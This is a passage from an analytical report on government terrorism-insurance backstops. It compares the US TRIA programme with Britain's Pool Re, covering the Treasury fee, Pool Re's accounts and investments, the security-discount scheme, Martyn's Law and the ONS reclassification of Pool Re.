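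A free backstop can save the government money. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack for which the government pays $10 billion and later recovers 140% of that. On average, it would pay $100 million a year and recover $140 million, a gain of $40 million a year before the cost of borrowing the money until it is recovered.

Despite this average, the government would not recover everything after an exceptionally large attack. Beider and Torregrosa add that it could also lose money if a change of policy stopped it from collecting the surcharge as the law now requires. That seems plausible, since many of those paying the surcharge would never have bought terrorism insurance. In any case, the saving would come from policyholders, so the estimate shows that they would bear the cost, not that there is none.

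On CBO's average, TRIA's long-run cost to the government is below zero, so it would not count as subsidized under GAO's definition. But a private investor who promised to provide $10 billion at short notice would want to be paid for the risk, even with a right to recover the money over several years. If the cost of the cover includes that payment, TRIA is a subsidy, and CBO's figure is little help in estimating its size.

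Insurers point to the program's record. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, credits TRIA with two decades of construction "at almost no cost to the taxpayers". The government has never paid a claim, so the cost has been low so far. But that is weak evidence about the risk, because an attack with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 79% chance of not happening in 24 years.

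### Charging for it, or building a fund

The Congressional Research Service lists an upfront premium among the options for Congress, but notes that it would change the programme more than raising deductibles again would. GAO's "backstop charge", a fee only for the government's promise to cover losses, would fit TRIA fairly easily, since the government already recovers its losses afterwards.

American insurers, including captives, collected about $4.7 billion in terrorism premiums in 2025. If the US Treasury took half, as HM Treasury does with the premiums paid to Pool Re, it would receive roughly $2.4 billion a year. Half of all terrorism premiums since 2003 would come to about $39 billion before investment returns, or eight times the federal share of the Ashburn losses.

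These figures are almost certainly too high. Insurers set their premiums knowing that the federal layer cost them nothing. If they had been charged for it, they would have raised prices and sold less cover. A federal fund would also probably hold the government's own bonds, so after an attack the Treasury would have to borrow or raise taxes to redeem them, just as it would without a fund. Pool Re's reserve belongs to a separate company, which can invest it in other assets.

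A charge that reflected the risk would be very hard to set. The Federal Insurance Office modelled ransomware that spreads by itself through a common operating system, using data on the cyber policies of 61 insurers. The average loss was $239 million a year, but the model shows no loss in a 1-in-50 year, $3.3 billion in a 1-in-100 year and $49 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year. Almost all of that average therefore depends on guesses about years that no insurer has experienced. TRIA would apply only if the Treasury secretary certified the attack as terrorism, and the model does not estimate how likely that is.

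### The case for free cover

Supporters of the programme can point to how many businesses have terrorism insurance. It was included in 27% of policies in 2003, TRIA's first full year, in about 60% by 2006 and in 76% in 2025. The cover is cheap. Insurers charge nothing extra for it on nearly a third of the business, and where they do charge, the price averaged 2.3% to 2.8% of the whole premium between 2023 and 2025. This may be part of the reason that businesses in less obvious danger also take it. Take-up is slightly higher in the Midwest than in the Northeast, which includes New York, whereas British firms outside the big cities often declined Pool Re's cover.

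It is less clear how much of this is due to the government charging nothing. The backstop was already free in 2003, when only about a quarter of policies had the cover, so something else must have driven much of the later rise. Fear was fading and reinsurers were returning to the market. Aon, an insurance broker, told the Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80% since the programme began, but the same forces would have lowered it somewhat without the programme. Take-up has also fallen recently despite the free backing, from 51% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, measured by the value of property insured.

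Some insurers sell terrorism-only policies outside TRIA, without federal backing. These policies account for about a quarter of all premiums for terrorism-only cover. They cost an average of $54,731 in 2025, compared with $45,044 for similar policies inside the programme. The difference might reflect the value of federal backing, but the US Treasury cannot rule out that the policies outside TRIA cover more. They are also a very small market, at about $212 million a year, and do not show that private insurers could replace TRIA for everyone else.

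The argument from speed is stronger. TRIA could offer its full protection from the day it became law. Pool Re started with no reserve and got through its first year because the Bishopsgate claims were slow to settle.

Supporters also say that a free backstop leaves no capital idle, because businesses keep money they would otherwise pay into a fund for an attack that may never come. Pool Re invests its reserve, so that money is not entirely idle. But a reserve has to be in assets that its managers can sell quickly after an attack, and the businesses that paid into it might well have found better uses for the money.

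### The case against

The usual economic objection to a free backstop is that it has no price to reflect risk. An insurer of Manhattan towers and an insurer of Iowa warehouses both pay nothing for the federal layer, although it is worth far more to the first. If they collect the same premiums, they also have the same deductible. The surcharge could correct some of this, since the Treasury may vary it by place and type of insurance, but it is charged only after an attack, when owners have already decided where to build and how well to protect their buildings.

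The price signal is weaker than it should be, but it still exists. Insurers bear the whole deductible and a fifth of the losses above it, so they still have reason to charge more where the danger is greater. In workers' compensation, where they charge separately for terrorism, the charge is 19% of the premium in Washington, DC and 0.3% in Vermont. In 2025, policies that cover only terrorism, which mostly go to customers at higher risk, cost $554 for each $1 million of cover, compared with $27 for terrorism cover included in a wider policy.

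Neil Hamilton's warning that free reinsurance would make a temporary scheme permanent fits TRIA rather well. Congress has renewed the three-year programme four times, and the Congressional Research Service sees little success in developing a private replacement. Insurers can buy more private terrorism reinsurance than they could in 2002, but the supply has grown more slowly than that of reinsurance for natural disasters. Pool Re pays a fee and has lasted even longer, so the lack of a charge cannot fully explain why TRIA has persisted.

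TRIA is also gradually shifting risk back to insurers. Deductibles are a fixed share of premiums, so as premiums rise, insurers bear more of any loss without a vote in Congress. The industry-wide retention rose from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. This can continue only up to a point. Grande's association told the Treasury that if deductibles rose much further, selling terrorism cover would become a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers. The Federal Insurance Office agrees that private insurers could not take over the whole risk, but its evidence includes comments from 18 organisations, most of them insurers, brokers or large customers who get the backstop for free.

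### Renewal

The American backstop has no fund of its own, so it depends entirely on the law that created it, TRIA. Congress failed to renew TRIA before the end of 2014, and the programme lapsed for 12 days. Insurers now protect themselves with policy clauses that cancel the terrorism cover if TRIA expires. Pool Re would still have its reserve if it lost its government backing.

TRIA is due to expire on 31 December 2027, but insurers face a problem a year earlier because a twelve-month policy that begins after 1 January 2027 runs past the expiry date. One trade group told the Treasury that insurers would begin excluding terrorism from such policies.

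Both houses of Congress have voted to extend the programme by seven years, to the end of 2034. The House passed its bill on 29 June 2026 by 373 votes to 15, and the Senate passed a different one without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The Senate bill only changes the date. The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029 and require the Treasury to give notice during the certification process. Neither bill would introduce a charge or a fund, or change how insurers and the government share losses.

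The two houses must still agree on one text, and insurers have pressed them to do so before the end of the year (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*). No final law had been reported by early December 2026. If none passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, both bills lapse and the next Congress must start again.

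## 2015 onward: what Pool Re pays the Treasury

Unlike Congress, HM Treasury charged for its backing from the start, but until 2015 the fee was normally only 10% of premiums. By September 2014 Pool Re's fund had grown to £5.5 billion, and the Treasury wanted a much larger fee.

### The 2015 deal

According to Insurance Insider's *Government threatens to remove Pool Re guarantee*, the Treasury threatened to withdraw its backing unless Pool Re's board and members accepted a large increase in the fee. Pool Re had little bargaining power, because no private reinsurer would have sold it an unlimited guarantee.

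The members did win a concession. In the week they were due to vote on the increase, Business Insurance (2014) reported that the Treasury would continue to offset the fees against any loan it had to make. If Pool Re ever runs out of its own money, the Treasury will therefore return the fees it has collected before it lends new money.

The members also gained a larger dividend. They now receive 25% of Pool Re's annual profit, including investment earnings, instead of 10% of the profit on a year's business.

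In a written answer to MPs, Andrea Leadsom, then a Treasury minister, called the deal "fair and proportionate compensation" for taxpayers, who backed the guarantee (Parallel Parliament, *Pool Reinsurance Company*, 2015). In another answer, also on Parallel Parliament, she estimated that the deal would raise an extra £50 million for the government in 2014/15 and £175 million a year after that. The government and the insurers would each receive about £55 million a year in additional payments.

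These estimates are consistent if premiums were about £300 million. Raising the Treasury's share of premiums from 10% to 50% would bring in another £120 million, and the additional £55 million brings the total to £175 million. If the £55 million was a quarter of Pool Re's profit, the Treasury expected that profit to be about £220 million a year.

The forecast was fairly accurate. Pool Re paid the Treasury an average of £221 million a year from 2018 to 2021, roughly £190 million a year more than if it had paid 10% of its premiums.

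### How the contract sets the fee

Pool Re and the Treasury have replaced their agreement three times since 2015, but the current one keeps the same percentages. Under HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), the Treasury's fee is 50% of the premiums that members pay for each year of cover (1 April to 31 March), plus 25% of Pool Re's annual profit if members have received a dividend for that year.

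The contract defines annual profit as the year's increase in retained earnings, which are the profits Pool Re has kept since it was founded. If the company has less than that available to distribute, the lower figure applies. The calculation excludes the dividend and profit share paid for the previous year, so those payments do not reduce the next ones.

Article 11.3 requires Pool Re to pay members a dividend of 25% of the annual profit. Pool Re can skip the dividend only with the Treasury's consent, which the Treasury cannot unreasonably refuse. The Treasury gets no profit share in a year when members get no dividend. If Pool Re makes an annual profit of £100 million, the Treasury gets £25 million, the members get £25 million, and £50 million stays in the reserve.

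Pool Re pays the fee and the dividend only while it has a Surplus. The contract defines this, broadly, as the amount by which retained earnings exceed £1 billion after some adjustments, such as adding back money due from private reinsurers. Retained earnings were £6,876.9 million on 31 March 2026, so the Surplus was about £5.9 billion.

If a very large attack in spring 2026 had cost Pool Re £6.4 billion after its private reinsurers paid their part, and Pool Re had not yet paid the fee for 2025–26, its retained earnings would have fallen to about £0.5 billion. With no Surplus, the Treasury could not have collected the fee, and dividends would have stopped until both sides agreed in writing to resume them.

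Pool Re would still have owed the fee, with interest at two percentage points above SONIA, the Bank of England's measure of overnight interest rates. If a Surplus of £100 million had appeared in 2028, the Treasury could have collected up to that amount. But if there had still been no Surplus by 31 December 2028, Pool Re would no longer have owed the fee for 2025–26.

The fee therefore falls away when Pool Re can least afford it. A private reinsurer would be more likely to raise its price after an attack.

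### The accounts for 2025–26

The table shows where Pool Re's money came from and where it went in the year to 31 March 2026, using figures from Pool Re (2026). The row for running costs and other items is the amount needed to make the rest add up.

| Item | £m |
|---|---|
| Premiums from members (insurance revenue) | 266.7 |
| Investment result | 493.5 |
| Treasury fee: 50% of premiums | −131.9 |
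| Treasury fee: 25% of annual profit | −101.2 |
| Private retrocession | −52.2 |
| Tax | −99.8 |
| Running costs and other items | −69.6 |
| **Profit after tax** | **305.5** |

The Treasury's 50% is slightly less than half of insurance revenue because the contract and the accounts count premiums differently.

The two parts of the fee add up to £233.1 million, or 87% of insurance revenue. At the old rate of 10%, Pool Re would have owed about £27 million. Private retrocession cost a further £52.2 million. The total of £285.3 million was £18.6 million more than members paid in premiums, and it excludes Pool Re's running costs.

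Most of the profit share comes out of investment returns, so the 87% figure overstates the burden on premiums. Before the Treasury took its quarter of the profit, Pool Re had made about £407 million after tax, of which about £394 million came from investments. The other £13 million or so was what remained of premiums after the Treasury's half, the private retrocession and the running costs.

If the investments had earned nothing, the profit share would have been around £3 million and the total fee about £135 million. Pool Re would have roughly broken even, even though it paid no claims that year. Its premiums now pay for the guarantee, the private cover and the running of the company, leaving very little to save for future attacks. Premiums did much to build the reserve during the IRA's bombing campaign, but the reserve's growth now depends on investment returns.

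The fund rose 2.6% during the year, from £7,257 million to £7,447 million, although its investments returned 6.9%. Most of the difference went on the Treasury fee, tax and the members' dividend. Pool Re also refunded more than £115 million of premiums to members when it changed the form of its reinsurance contracts in April 2025. Without that one-off refund, the fund would have grown by about £300 million.

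### Dividends and the size of the fee from year to year

Pool Re paid its members £86.4 million in September 2025 as their share of the profit for 2024–25. Each member's share depends on how much premium it pays. The dividend was about a third of a year's premiums, so reinsurance cost members about two-thirds of the stated price. Members received £597 million in dividends between 2016 and 2025.

HM Treasury (2022) puts the members' share at 50% of investment income, but the contract gives them 25% of profit, and past dividends match the contract. For 2019, for example, Pool Re made £310.4 million before the Treasury's profit share. The Treasury took 25% of this, or £77.6 million, which left the £232.8 million profit reported in Pool Re's *Annual Report 2019* (2022). The members also received £77.6 million.

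The table shows how the fee has varied. The 2019 and 2020 figures come from applying the contract's formula to Pool Re's published premiums and dividends.

| Year | Investment result (£m) | 50% of premiums (£m) | 25% of annual profit (£m) | Fee for the year (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 272.5 | 158.6 | 77.6 | 236.2 |
| 2020 | 61.7 | 142.5 | 31.1 | 173.6 |
| 2024–25 | 438.1 | 129.0 | 86.4 | 215.4 |
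| 2025–26 | 493.5 | 131.9 | 101.2 | 233.1 |

The fee fell by about £63 million between 2019 and 2020. Three-quarters of the fall was in the profit share, which shrank after a poor year for investments. The Treasury's risk from terrorism is unlikely to have also fallen by a quarter. The fee rose by £18 million between 2024–25 and 2025–26, mostly because investments had done well.

Pool Re does not pay the whole fee in the year to which it relates. It paid the Treasury £270 million in 2019 and £223.7 million in 2020. This delay can reduce the reserve when a bad year follows a good one. In 2020 Pool Re's investments earned only £61.7 million, but it had to pay the Treasury and give members their large dividend for 2019, and the fund shrank by about £80 million.

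Pool Re had paid the Treasury a total of £1.8 billion by March 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2022–23* (2023). By March 2026 it had paid £2.37 billion, about four-fifths of it since the start of 2018.

### How Pool Re invests the reserve

Pool Re needs to be able to sell its investments quickly after an attack and at close to the price it expected. Pool Re says in its *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) that profit is not its main objective and that it invests any surplus to meet future claims.

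Much of Pool Re's money is in bonds issued by financially strong companies around the world, and some is in government bonds. About 10% is in shares. It also holds riskier loans and bonds, and uses trading strategies meant to make money whether or not markets rise. Richard Roberts, its chief finance and investment officer, said that every type of investment made money in 2025–26 and that bonds contributed a large part of the return.

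Pool Re has committed about £128 million, or 1.7% of the fund, to venture capital funds that back new technology for national security, which supports its purpose more directly than the rest of the fund does. This money would be hard to get back quickly, but the sum is too small to affect Pool Re's ability to pay claims.

Even a cautious portfolio can lose value. The fund fell from £6.9 billion at the end of 2021 to £6.7 billion in March 2023, as rising interest rates pushed down bond prices and Pool Re paid a £72 million dividend for 2021. A very large attack could also hurt the markets just when Pool Re had to sell assets, although holding assets from many countries should reduce that risk.

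Ordinary British insurers must hold more capital if they buy riskier assets, under rules that came from the European Union's Solvency II law. Pool Re is exempt because it has the Treasury's guarantee. Roberts said Pool Re can therefore choose investments for their expected return and risk, and can buy some that other insurers avoid.

This freedom is an easily overlooked benefit of the guarantee. It also creates some moral hazard, because the members take a quarter of the profit from a good year, while the Treasury stands behind the fund if heavy investment losses coincide with a large attack. Pool Re holds mostly high-quality bonds, which suggests that it has not taken much advantage of the freedom.

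### What the same money would buy from private reinsurers

The best available comparison for the fee is the price private reinsurers charge Pool Re. In March 2025, more than 60 of them agreed to provide £2.75 billion of cover, up from £2.4 billion (Pool Re, 2025). The cover applies to Pool Re's total losses above a set level.

Pool Re paid £52.2 million for £2.75 billion of cover, a rate on line of 1.9%. It also had £100 million of cover from a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if an attack is large enough. If the £52.2 million includes the cost of the bond, the rate was 1.8%. The earlier £2.4 billion programme cost £44.3 million, which is almost the same rate.

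At these rates, a fee of £233.1 million would buy between £12 billion and £13 billion of cover. In March 2026, Pool Re renewed its private reinsurance programme at a price 14% lower, after allowing for changes in risk. At that price, the fee would buy about £14 billion.

In practice nobody would sell Pool Re that much reinsurance. Many respondents to the Treasury's 2020 consultation on the scheme thought Pool Re was already buying all the reasonably priced reinsurance available (HM Treasury, 2022). They also noted that the commercial market did not offer cover for chemical, biological, radioactive and nuclear attacks, which the Treasury's guarantee includes.

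Private reinsurers pay before the Treasury does, so they are more likely to have to pay. As of March 2026, Pool Re's members, reserve and private cover would together provide about £10.7 billion before Pool Re needed anything from the Treasury. The Treasury would then return the £2.37 billion of past fees before lending any money, and Pool Re would have to repay any loan in full, with interest. All of this should make the Treasury's cover cheaper per pound than the private cover. But the private cover stops at £2.75 billion, and the Treasury's has no limit.

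As a rough test of the fees, the next table shows how often the Treasury could make a payment of each of three sizes and still have the fees cover its costs, ignoring repayments and interest. The two larger amounts are caps the Treasury considered for its guarantee.

| Treasury pays | Fee as a share of the payment | Fees cover the cost if this happens once in |
|---|---|---|
| £10bn | 2.3% | 43 years |
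| £30bn | 0.8% | 129 years |
| £100bn | 0.2% | 429 years |

The fee would look expensive if the Treasury could never have to pay more than £10 billion. Pool Re would be paying the Treasury a higher rate than it pays private reinsurers, even though it is less likely to use the Treasury's cover and would have to repay most of what it drew. The fee looks much more reasonable for cover up to £100 billion. A nuclear attack on London could plausibly cost that much, and nobody knows whether to expect one every 400 years or every 40,000.

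Another way to value the guarantee is to estimate what it would cost Pool Re to replace it with capital. The broker Guy Carpenter estimated for the Treasury's review that, without the guarantee, Pool Re would need £12.5 billion of capital for conventional bomb attacks alone, £5.6 billion more than its fund held at the time. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year to put that £5.6 billion at risk, as in the earthquake example earlier, it would cost Pool Re £280 million a year, a little more than the fee.

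This estimate may well be too high. Guy Carpenter used a standard formula, and the Treasury noted that a model designed for Pool Re could give a much lower figure. Guy Carpenter also arranges Pool Re's private reinsurance, so it has an interest in how much protection Pool Re is judged to need. However, the estimate leaves out nuclear and chemical attacks, which would increase the capital required. The fee seems to be within the range a commercial seller might charge, but that range is very wide.

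### A price, a profit share or a tax

In 2014 only the government could provide Pool Re with an unlimited guarantee, and it threatened to stop doing so. The Treasury could therefore have obtained a large fee increase whether or not the new fee matched the risk. HM Treasury (2025) describes its agreements with Pool Re as setting out the "commercial terms" of the scheme, but Pool Re could not look for another seller, as a buyer in an ordinary commercial deal can.

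There is a good case for calling the fee a tax, because the money goes into the government's general account and the government was counting on it before the new terms took effect. Insurance Insider's *Autumn statement reveals new Pool Re income* reported that the Treasury had set out the effect of the fivefold increase on the public finances. Pool Re itself lists the boost to public finances among the benefits it provides.

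Pool Re also pays tax on its investment returns, though as a mutual it pays none on its insurance business. This tax came to £99.8 million in 2025–26, some of it paid abroad. The tax and the fee together total up to £333 million, compared with £266.7 million in premiums. Members could fairly object that the government is taking income from a fund it did not pay for. In Pool Re's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the chair points out that members' premiums built up the assets.

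Unlike most taxpayers, Pool Re would get its money back when it suffered a loss, so the 2014 concession makes the fee partly a deposit. It is a poor deposit because the contract adds no interest, and a pound that Pool Re paid in 2018 will still count as a pound in 2040. The Treasury would also have to raise the money again after an attack. Still, the right to get back £2.37 billion has some value. Insurers may also leave Pool Re, whereas they could not opt out of a tax, although they would struggle to find similar cover elsewhere.

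The Treasury's consultation provides little evidence of whether the people paying the fee thought it was fair. The Treasury's summary of the responses contains no complaint about the fee, but none of the consultation's 24 questions was about it. There were 53 responses, including 22 from insurance firms, of which 18 were members of Pool Re. No respondent wanted to close the scheme, and most feared that removing or limiting the guarantee would disrupt the market.

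A few respondents thought that cheaper policies would persuade more small businesses to buy terrorism cover. Without the Treasury's 50% share, Pool Re could halve its prices and keep the same income from premiums. It is uncertain how much of that saving would reach customers, since insurers set their own prices. Respondents also blamed low awareness of the risk for small businesses not buying cover. Other respondents wanted to cap the guarantee, partly to make competition fairer for private reinsurers, which implies they thought Pool Re had an advantage that the fee did not fully cancel out.

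"Profit share" is probably the most accurate name for the arrangement, and Pool Re uses a similar phrase in its accounts. The Treasury takes the same percentage of profit as the company's owners do, and only when they are paid. But Pool Re owes the Treasury half of the premiums even in a year when it makes a loss, as long as it has a Surplus. The profit share made up only about 9% of the fee for 2018, when profit was low, and 43% for 2025–26.

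The Treasury has admitted that the fee does not follow its risk closely. In its 2022 review, it considered letting members keep more of the losses from conventional attacks. Members would then keep more of the premium too, and the Treasury would lose half of any fall in Pool Re's premiums, or £20 million if they fell by £40 million. Yet the Treasury's cost after a £30 billion attack would hardly change, since members would cover only slightly more of the first losses. It concluded that higher retentions would "rapidly reduce" its income but make little difference to the most extreme risks.

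This gives the Treasury a financial reason to keep business in Pool Re, although its stated policy is to return as much risk as possible to private insurers. In 2022 the Treasury said it would approve higher retentions only if any fall in its income matched a fall in its risk. The 2025 agreement nevertheless kept both percentages. Higher retentions have not reduced the Treasury's income so far. Members' combined retentions rose from £275 million to £452 million in April 2025, but the Treasury's half of the premiums still rose slightly, from £129.0 million to £131.9 million.

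## Premium discounts for security measures

Until 2015, Pool Re charged owners the same rate whether or not they had spent heavily on security. On 13 May 2015, *Pool Re introduces reduced premium incentive* (Messenger, 2015) reported that the company had begun to offer a premium reduction of up to 2.5%.

Pool Re called its discount a loss mitigation credit. To earn it, a site's owner or operator had to take part in Crowded Places, a programme in which the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, a police unit, worked with busy sites on their security. Businesses could apply from 15 June, according to Insurance Insider's *Pool Re begins discounts for good risk management*. Members did not have to pass the credit on. Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re launches incentive for working with terrorism initiative* presents doing so only as something for them to consider. Insurance Post's *Pool Re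 to encourage non-members to offer mitigation credit* reported that Pool Re also hoped insurers outside the pool would offer the credit.

The discount then rose in three steps.

| From | Discount | How a business earned it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Up to 2.5% | Taking part in Crowded Places |
| April 2018 | Up to 5% | Crowded Places, or a good score on VSAT |
| 2020 | 7.5% | A good score on VSAT |
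| October 2022 | 10% | A good score on a redesigned VSAT |
| April 2025 | None in Pool Re's guide to the scheme | |

### The questionnaire

VSAT, the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool, is a free online questionnaire about a company's security. Pool Re built it with ARL Partners, a security and risk management firm in London. The tool is open to companies with insured portfolios worth more than £50 million, unless the portfolio consists entirely of private homes.

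The multiple-choice questions cover five subjects: physical security, personnel security, information technology, good housekeeping, and risk management and emergency procedures. Each subject has between 10 and 35 questions. Software compares the answers with the British government's advice on good practice and rates the company red, amber or green on each subject. A company that reaches the required standard receives a certificate and sends it to its insurer or broker to claim the discount, which lasts three years.

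The company chooses who fills in the answers, and the software does not verify them. Pool Re's brochure for the tool describes automatic scoring and a free workshop afterwards, but no visit to check that the locks and cameras exist. Insurance Journal reported that the police approved VSAT under their Secured by Design scheme, but that approval applied to the questionnaire, not to anyone's building. Boston Manufacturers was stricter in 1865, when it inspected a mill before deciding what to charge.

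A company that falls short of the standard for a discount pays the normal rate, and Pool Re keeps the result confidential. This makes it safer to answer honestly, since the worst outcome is a list of things to fix. But a badly protected building therefore costs no more to insure than an average one, and the insurer may never learn of the problem.

### From the insurer to the policyholder

Until April 2025, the discount reduced the tariff rate that a member insurer paid Pool Re for each policy, but the insurer still decided what to charge its customer.

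Much of the saving probably reached the customer. Willis Towers Watson's *Pool Re broadens its reach*, a broker's briefing on the 2018 changes, explains that insurers tended to charge the tariff premium plus a small loading for the losses they bore themselves. Pool Re acknowledged in its *Members Note* (2024) that its tariff had "largely dictated" what the British market charged for terrorism cover. A customer with a broker could also see what the discount should be and ask for it.

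The Treasury takes half of Pool Re's premiums, so it bore half of the discount. If Pool Re took £1,000 off a premium, the Treasury received £500 less.

### What the discount was worth

In 2020, Pool Re cut its standard rate for business interruption cover, which pays for lost trade, from 0.019% to 0.017% of the sum insured, according to Insurance Journal. At the new rate, the premium for a company with £100 million of this cover was £17,000 a year. The VSAT discount, then 7.5%, saved the company £1,275 a year, or £3,825 over the three years a certificate lasts.

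A full-time security guard on the 2020 minimum wage of £8.72 an hour would have cost about £18,000 a year, so the saving would have paid for less than four weeks of the guard's work. To pay the guard for a full year from this discount alone, the company would have needed about £1.4 billion of business interruption cover.

The company would also have saved on its property cover, whose rate depended on location. In 1993 Neil Hamilton put the price of covering a £100 million city-centre block at £50,000 to £75,000 a year. Even at twice that price, a 10% discount would have saved at most £15,000, less than the guard's wages.

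So the discount was far too small to persuade most companies to hire guards or install barriers they did not already want. It could pay for cheaper measures, such as rehearsing an evacuation or keeping better track of visitors' passes, and for the time spent answering the questions. A very large landlord might save enough to pay for more, but it would also have more buildings to protect.

Pool Re's web page *Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool* includes testimonials from two users. The retailer Next said the tool showed where its security was good and where it needed to improve, and called the return on investment "incredibly high". JLL, a property manager, used the tool for a large landlord, which learned how mature its security was and obtained a discount. Pool Re chose these testimonials, so they are weak evidence of the typical user's experience. JLL mentions no new security measures,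 so the discount may have rewarded the landlord for what it was already doing.

Discounts for existing security give owners of safer buildings less reason to drop the cover and leave the pool with the riskier ones, but they do not reduce anyone's losses.

Security also affected the price much less than some other factors did. Under the 2018 rules, according to Willis Towers Watson, a company got 5% off for its security and 6% off if it agreed to bear the first £1 million of a loss. Owners of pipelines, railway track and similar infrastructure got 80% off the rate for those assets. Insurance Journal reports that when the VSAT discount rose to 10% in October 2022, Pool Re also cut its prices by about 20% outside central London. Owners there did not have to answer any security questions to get that cut.

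### Whether it reduced losses

Pool Re reports that use of VSAT had risen by 40% by March 2024, but gives no starting figure, so the increase could be from 50 companies to 70 or from 1,000 to 1,400. Pool Re does not mention the tool in its lists of achievements for the following two years.

No published study appears to have measured whether companies with the discount suffered fewer or smaller losses. Such a study would be very hard to do because Pool Re has paid only about £30 million in claims since the end of 2002. Even if better security had cut that by a tenth, the difference would be about £3 million, spread over more than two decades and a handful of attacks.

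Without such data, the case for the discount depends on how security works, and a company's own precautions may not save Pool Re much. If guards at one office tower lead a terrorist to bomb the tower next door, the first owner is better off, but Pool Re probably reinsures both. It gains only if the attacker gives up, gets caught or picks a target where the damage is smaller.

A building can also be damaged by an attack aimed at somebody else. The Bishopsgate bomb damaged property across a district, and the neighbouring buildings' own security would have done little to protect them. Suppose half of a company's premium covers damage from such attacks, which its own security hardly affects. To justify a 10% discount on the whole premium, its precautions would have to reduce the other half of the risk by a fifth. They might do so, but a questionnaire cannot establish that they do.

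Some of the measures that earn a discount under VSAT are meant to save lives. A good evacuation plan could save more lives than anything else a company does, but Pool Re does not cover injuries, and evacuating a building does not reduce repair costs. The British government still has good reason to encourage such plans, and it was paying half of the discount.

### After the tariff

The security discount seems to have ended in its old form in April 2025, when Pool Re stopped charging a tariff on each policy and began pricing each member's whole portfolio with its own model of terrorism risk. In its guide to the new scheme, Pool Re (2024) lists discounts of 3% to 10% for locations where the most a policy can pay is well below the value of the property, but none for security. Since Pool Re kept one kind of discount for individual locations, it could presumably have kept the security discount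 too.

Pool Re's brochure and web page for VSAT both offer a 10% discount for three years. Neither is dated, and the offer makes most sense under the old tariff. An insurer can still give a customer a discount at its own expense.

The new pricing makes it harder to reward a single customer for improving its security. Suppose a member pays Pool Re £5 million a year for its whole portfolio, and one customer accounts for £17,000 of that. If the customer improves its security enough to deserve 10% off, the member's premium should fall by £1,700, or about 0.03%. Pool Re also smooths its prices from year to year, which could hide a reduction that small.

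The model also may not take account of an owner's precautions. Pool Re has developed a way of scoring sites by the intentions and abilities of the terrorists who might attack them, and uses it in the model and in reviews of about 200 major policyholders. The scores may well predict attacks better than postcodes do, but the owner of a famous landmark can do little to make it less attractive to terrorists.

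Insurers now have more reason to care about security because they keep more of the first losses. In several of Pool Re's examples, a member insurer has an annual retention of £7.5 million. If an arson attack did £3 million of damage to a customer's shop, and the insurer had no other terrorism losses that year, it would pay the whole claim. A sprinkler system or a night guard that prevented the damage would save the insurer £3 million, so the insurer might offer a larger discount than Pool Re did. This incentive works best for attacks that cost the insurer less than its retention.

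### Paying for prevention directly

Pool Re can also spend its own money on reducing the risk. This avoids some of the difficulties with discounts, because a measure that helps the police stop attacks anywhere in Great Britain does not just move them from one insured building to another. A £10 million project would pay for itself if it removed a 1% chance of a £1 billion loss.

The Treasury limits how much Pool Re can spend on prevention, because that money is then unavailable to pay claims. Under the Retrocession Agreement, Pool Re needs the Treasury's consent to spend more than 0.5% of its assets on a single project to reduce terrorism risk, or more than 1% on all such projects in a year. Investments alongside the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government programme that backs security technology, have a separate limit of 3%.

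Taking the £7.4 billion fund as a rough measure of Pool Re's assets gives these amounts:

| Spending without Treasury consent | Limit | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| One risk-reduction project | 0.5% of assets | £37m |
| All such projects in a year | 1% of assets | £74m |
| Investments alongside the government's security fund | 3% of assets | £222m |

Giving every policyholder a 10% discount would have cost about £27 million in 2025–26. Pool Re could spend nearly three times that amount on prevention each year without asking the Treasury.

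The £128 million that Pool Re has committed to venture capital comes under the 3% limit. Pool Re may profit from these investments, but the technology they fund could take years to reach the police or other users.

Pool Re funds other projects through the Counter Terrorism Alliance, its partnership with the Home Office (the ministry responsible for policing and security). In 2025–26 it agreed to support four, including a hub for victims of terrorism. The hub may do much good, but it will not prevent property damage.

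Pool Re's consultancy, Pool Re Solutions, also advises large policyholders directly. It produced nine risk management reports in 2024–25 and completed six projects the following year. It has agreed to combine its on-site work with that of police security advisers, which is much closer to the mill inspection of 1865 than a questionnaire is. But at six to nine reports or projects a year, it would take more than twenty years to cover 200 major policyholders.

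### Martyn's Law

The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 may give insurers better information about security. It is known as Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, who was killed in the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, and it applies to many places open to the public, such as shops, hotels and concert halls. Operators of premises where at least 200 people may be present at once must have procedures for getting them to safety. If 800 or more may be present, operators must also take reasonable steps to make the premises less vulnerable. Businesses have until at least spring 2027 to prepare.

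Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, expects the law to influence underwriting without fundamentally changing the market. He says in an interview published by Pool Re that if the security industry developed a recognised rating, underwriters could give credit to an organisation that complied to an "excellent" standard.

An insurer would learn more from a venue's grade than from its compliance, because every venue the law covers should meet the minimum once the law is in force. A rating based on inspections would also be more reliable than VSAT, in which companies assess themselves.

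Even a good rating might be a poor guide to property damage, since the law exists mainly to protect people. The law also leaves out most private offices, including many of the City towers where a large bomb could cost Pool Re the most.

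## 2020 to 2026: the Treasury's review and the return of risk to private insurers

In February 2020 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) classified Pool Re, a company owned by private insurers, as part of central government. It backdated the classification to 8 March 1993, Pool Re's first day (Gangcuangco, *Pool Re classified as part of UK government*). Pool Re had not asked for the change and argued against it (Pool Re, 2022).

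The Office for National Statistics (ONS) classified Pool Re as part of central government because the Treasury's guarantee gave it controls over the company (HM Treasury, 2022). *ONS classifies Pool Re to the central government subsector* (Intelligent Insurer, 2020) describes the decision as a statistical matter with no direct effect on Pool Re's ownership, legal status or management. But the government applies its spending rules to any body that the ONS classifies this way, so it was no longer obvious whose money was in the reserve, which by then held about £6.7 billion.

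### Whose money the reserve is

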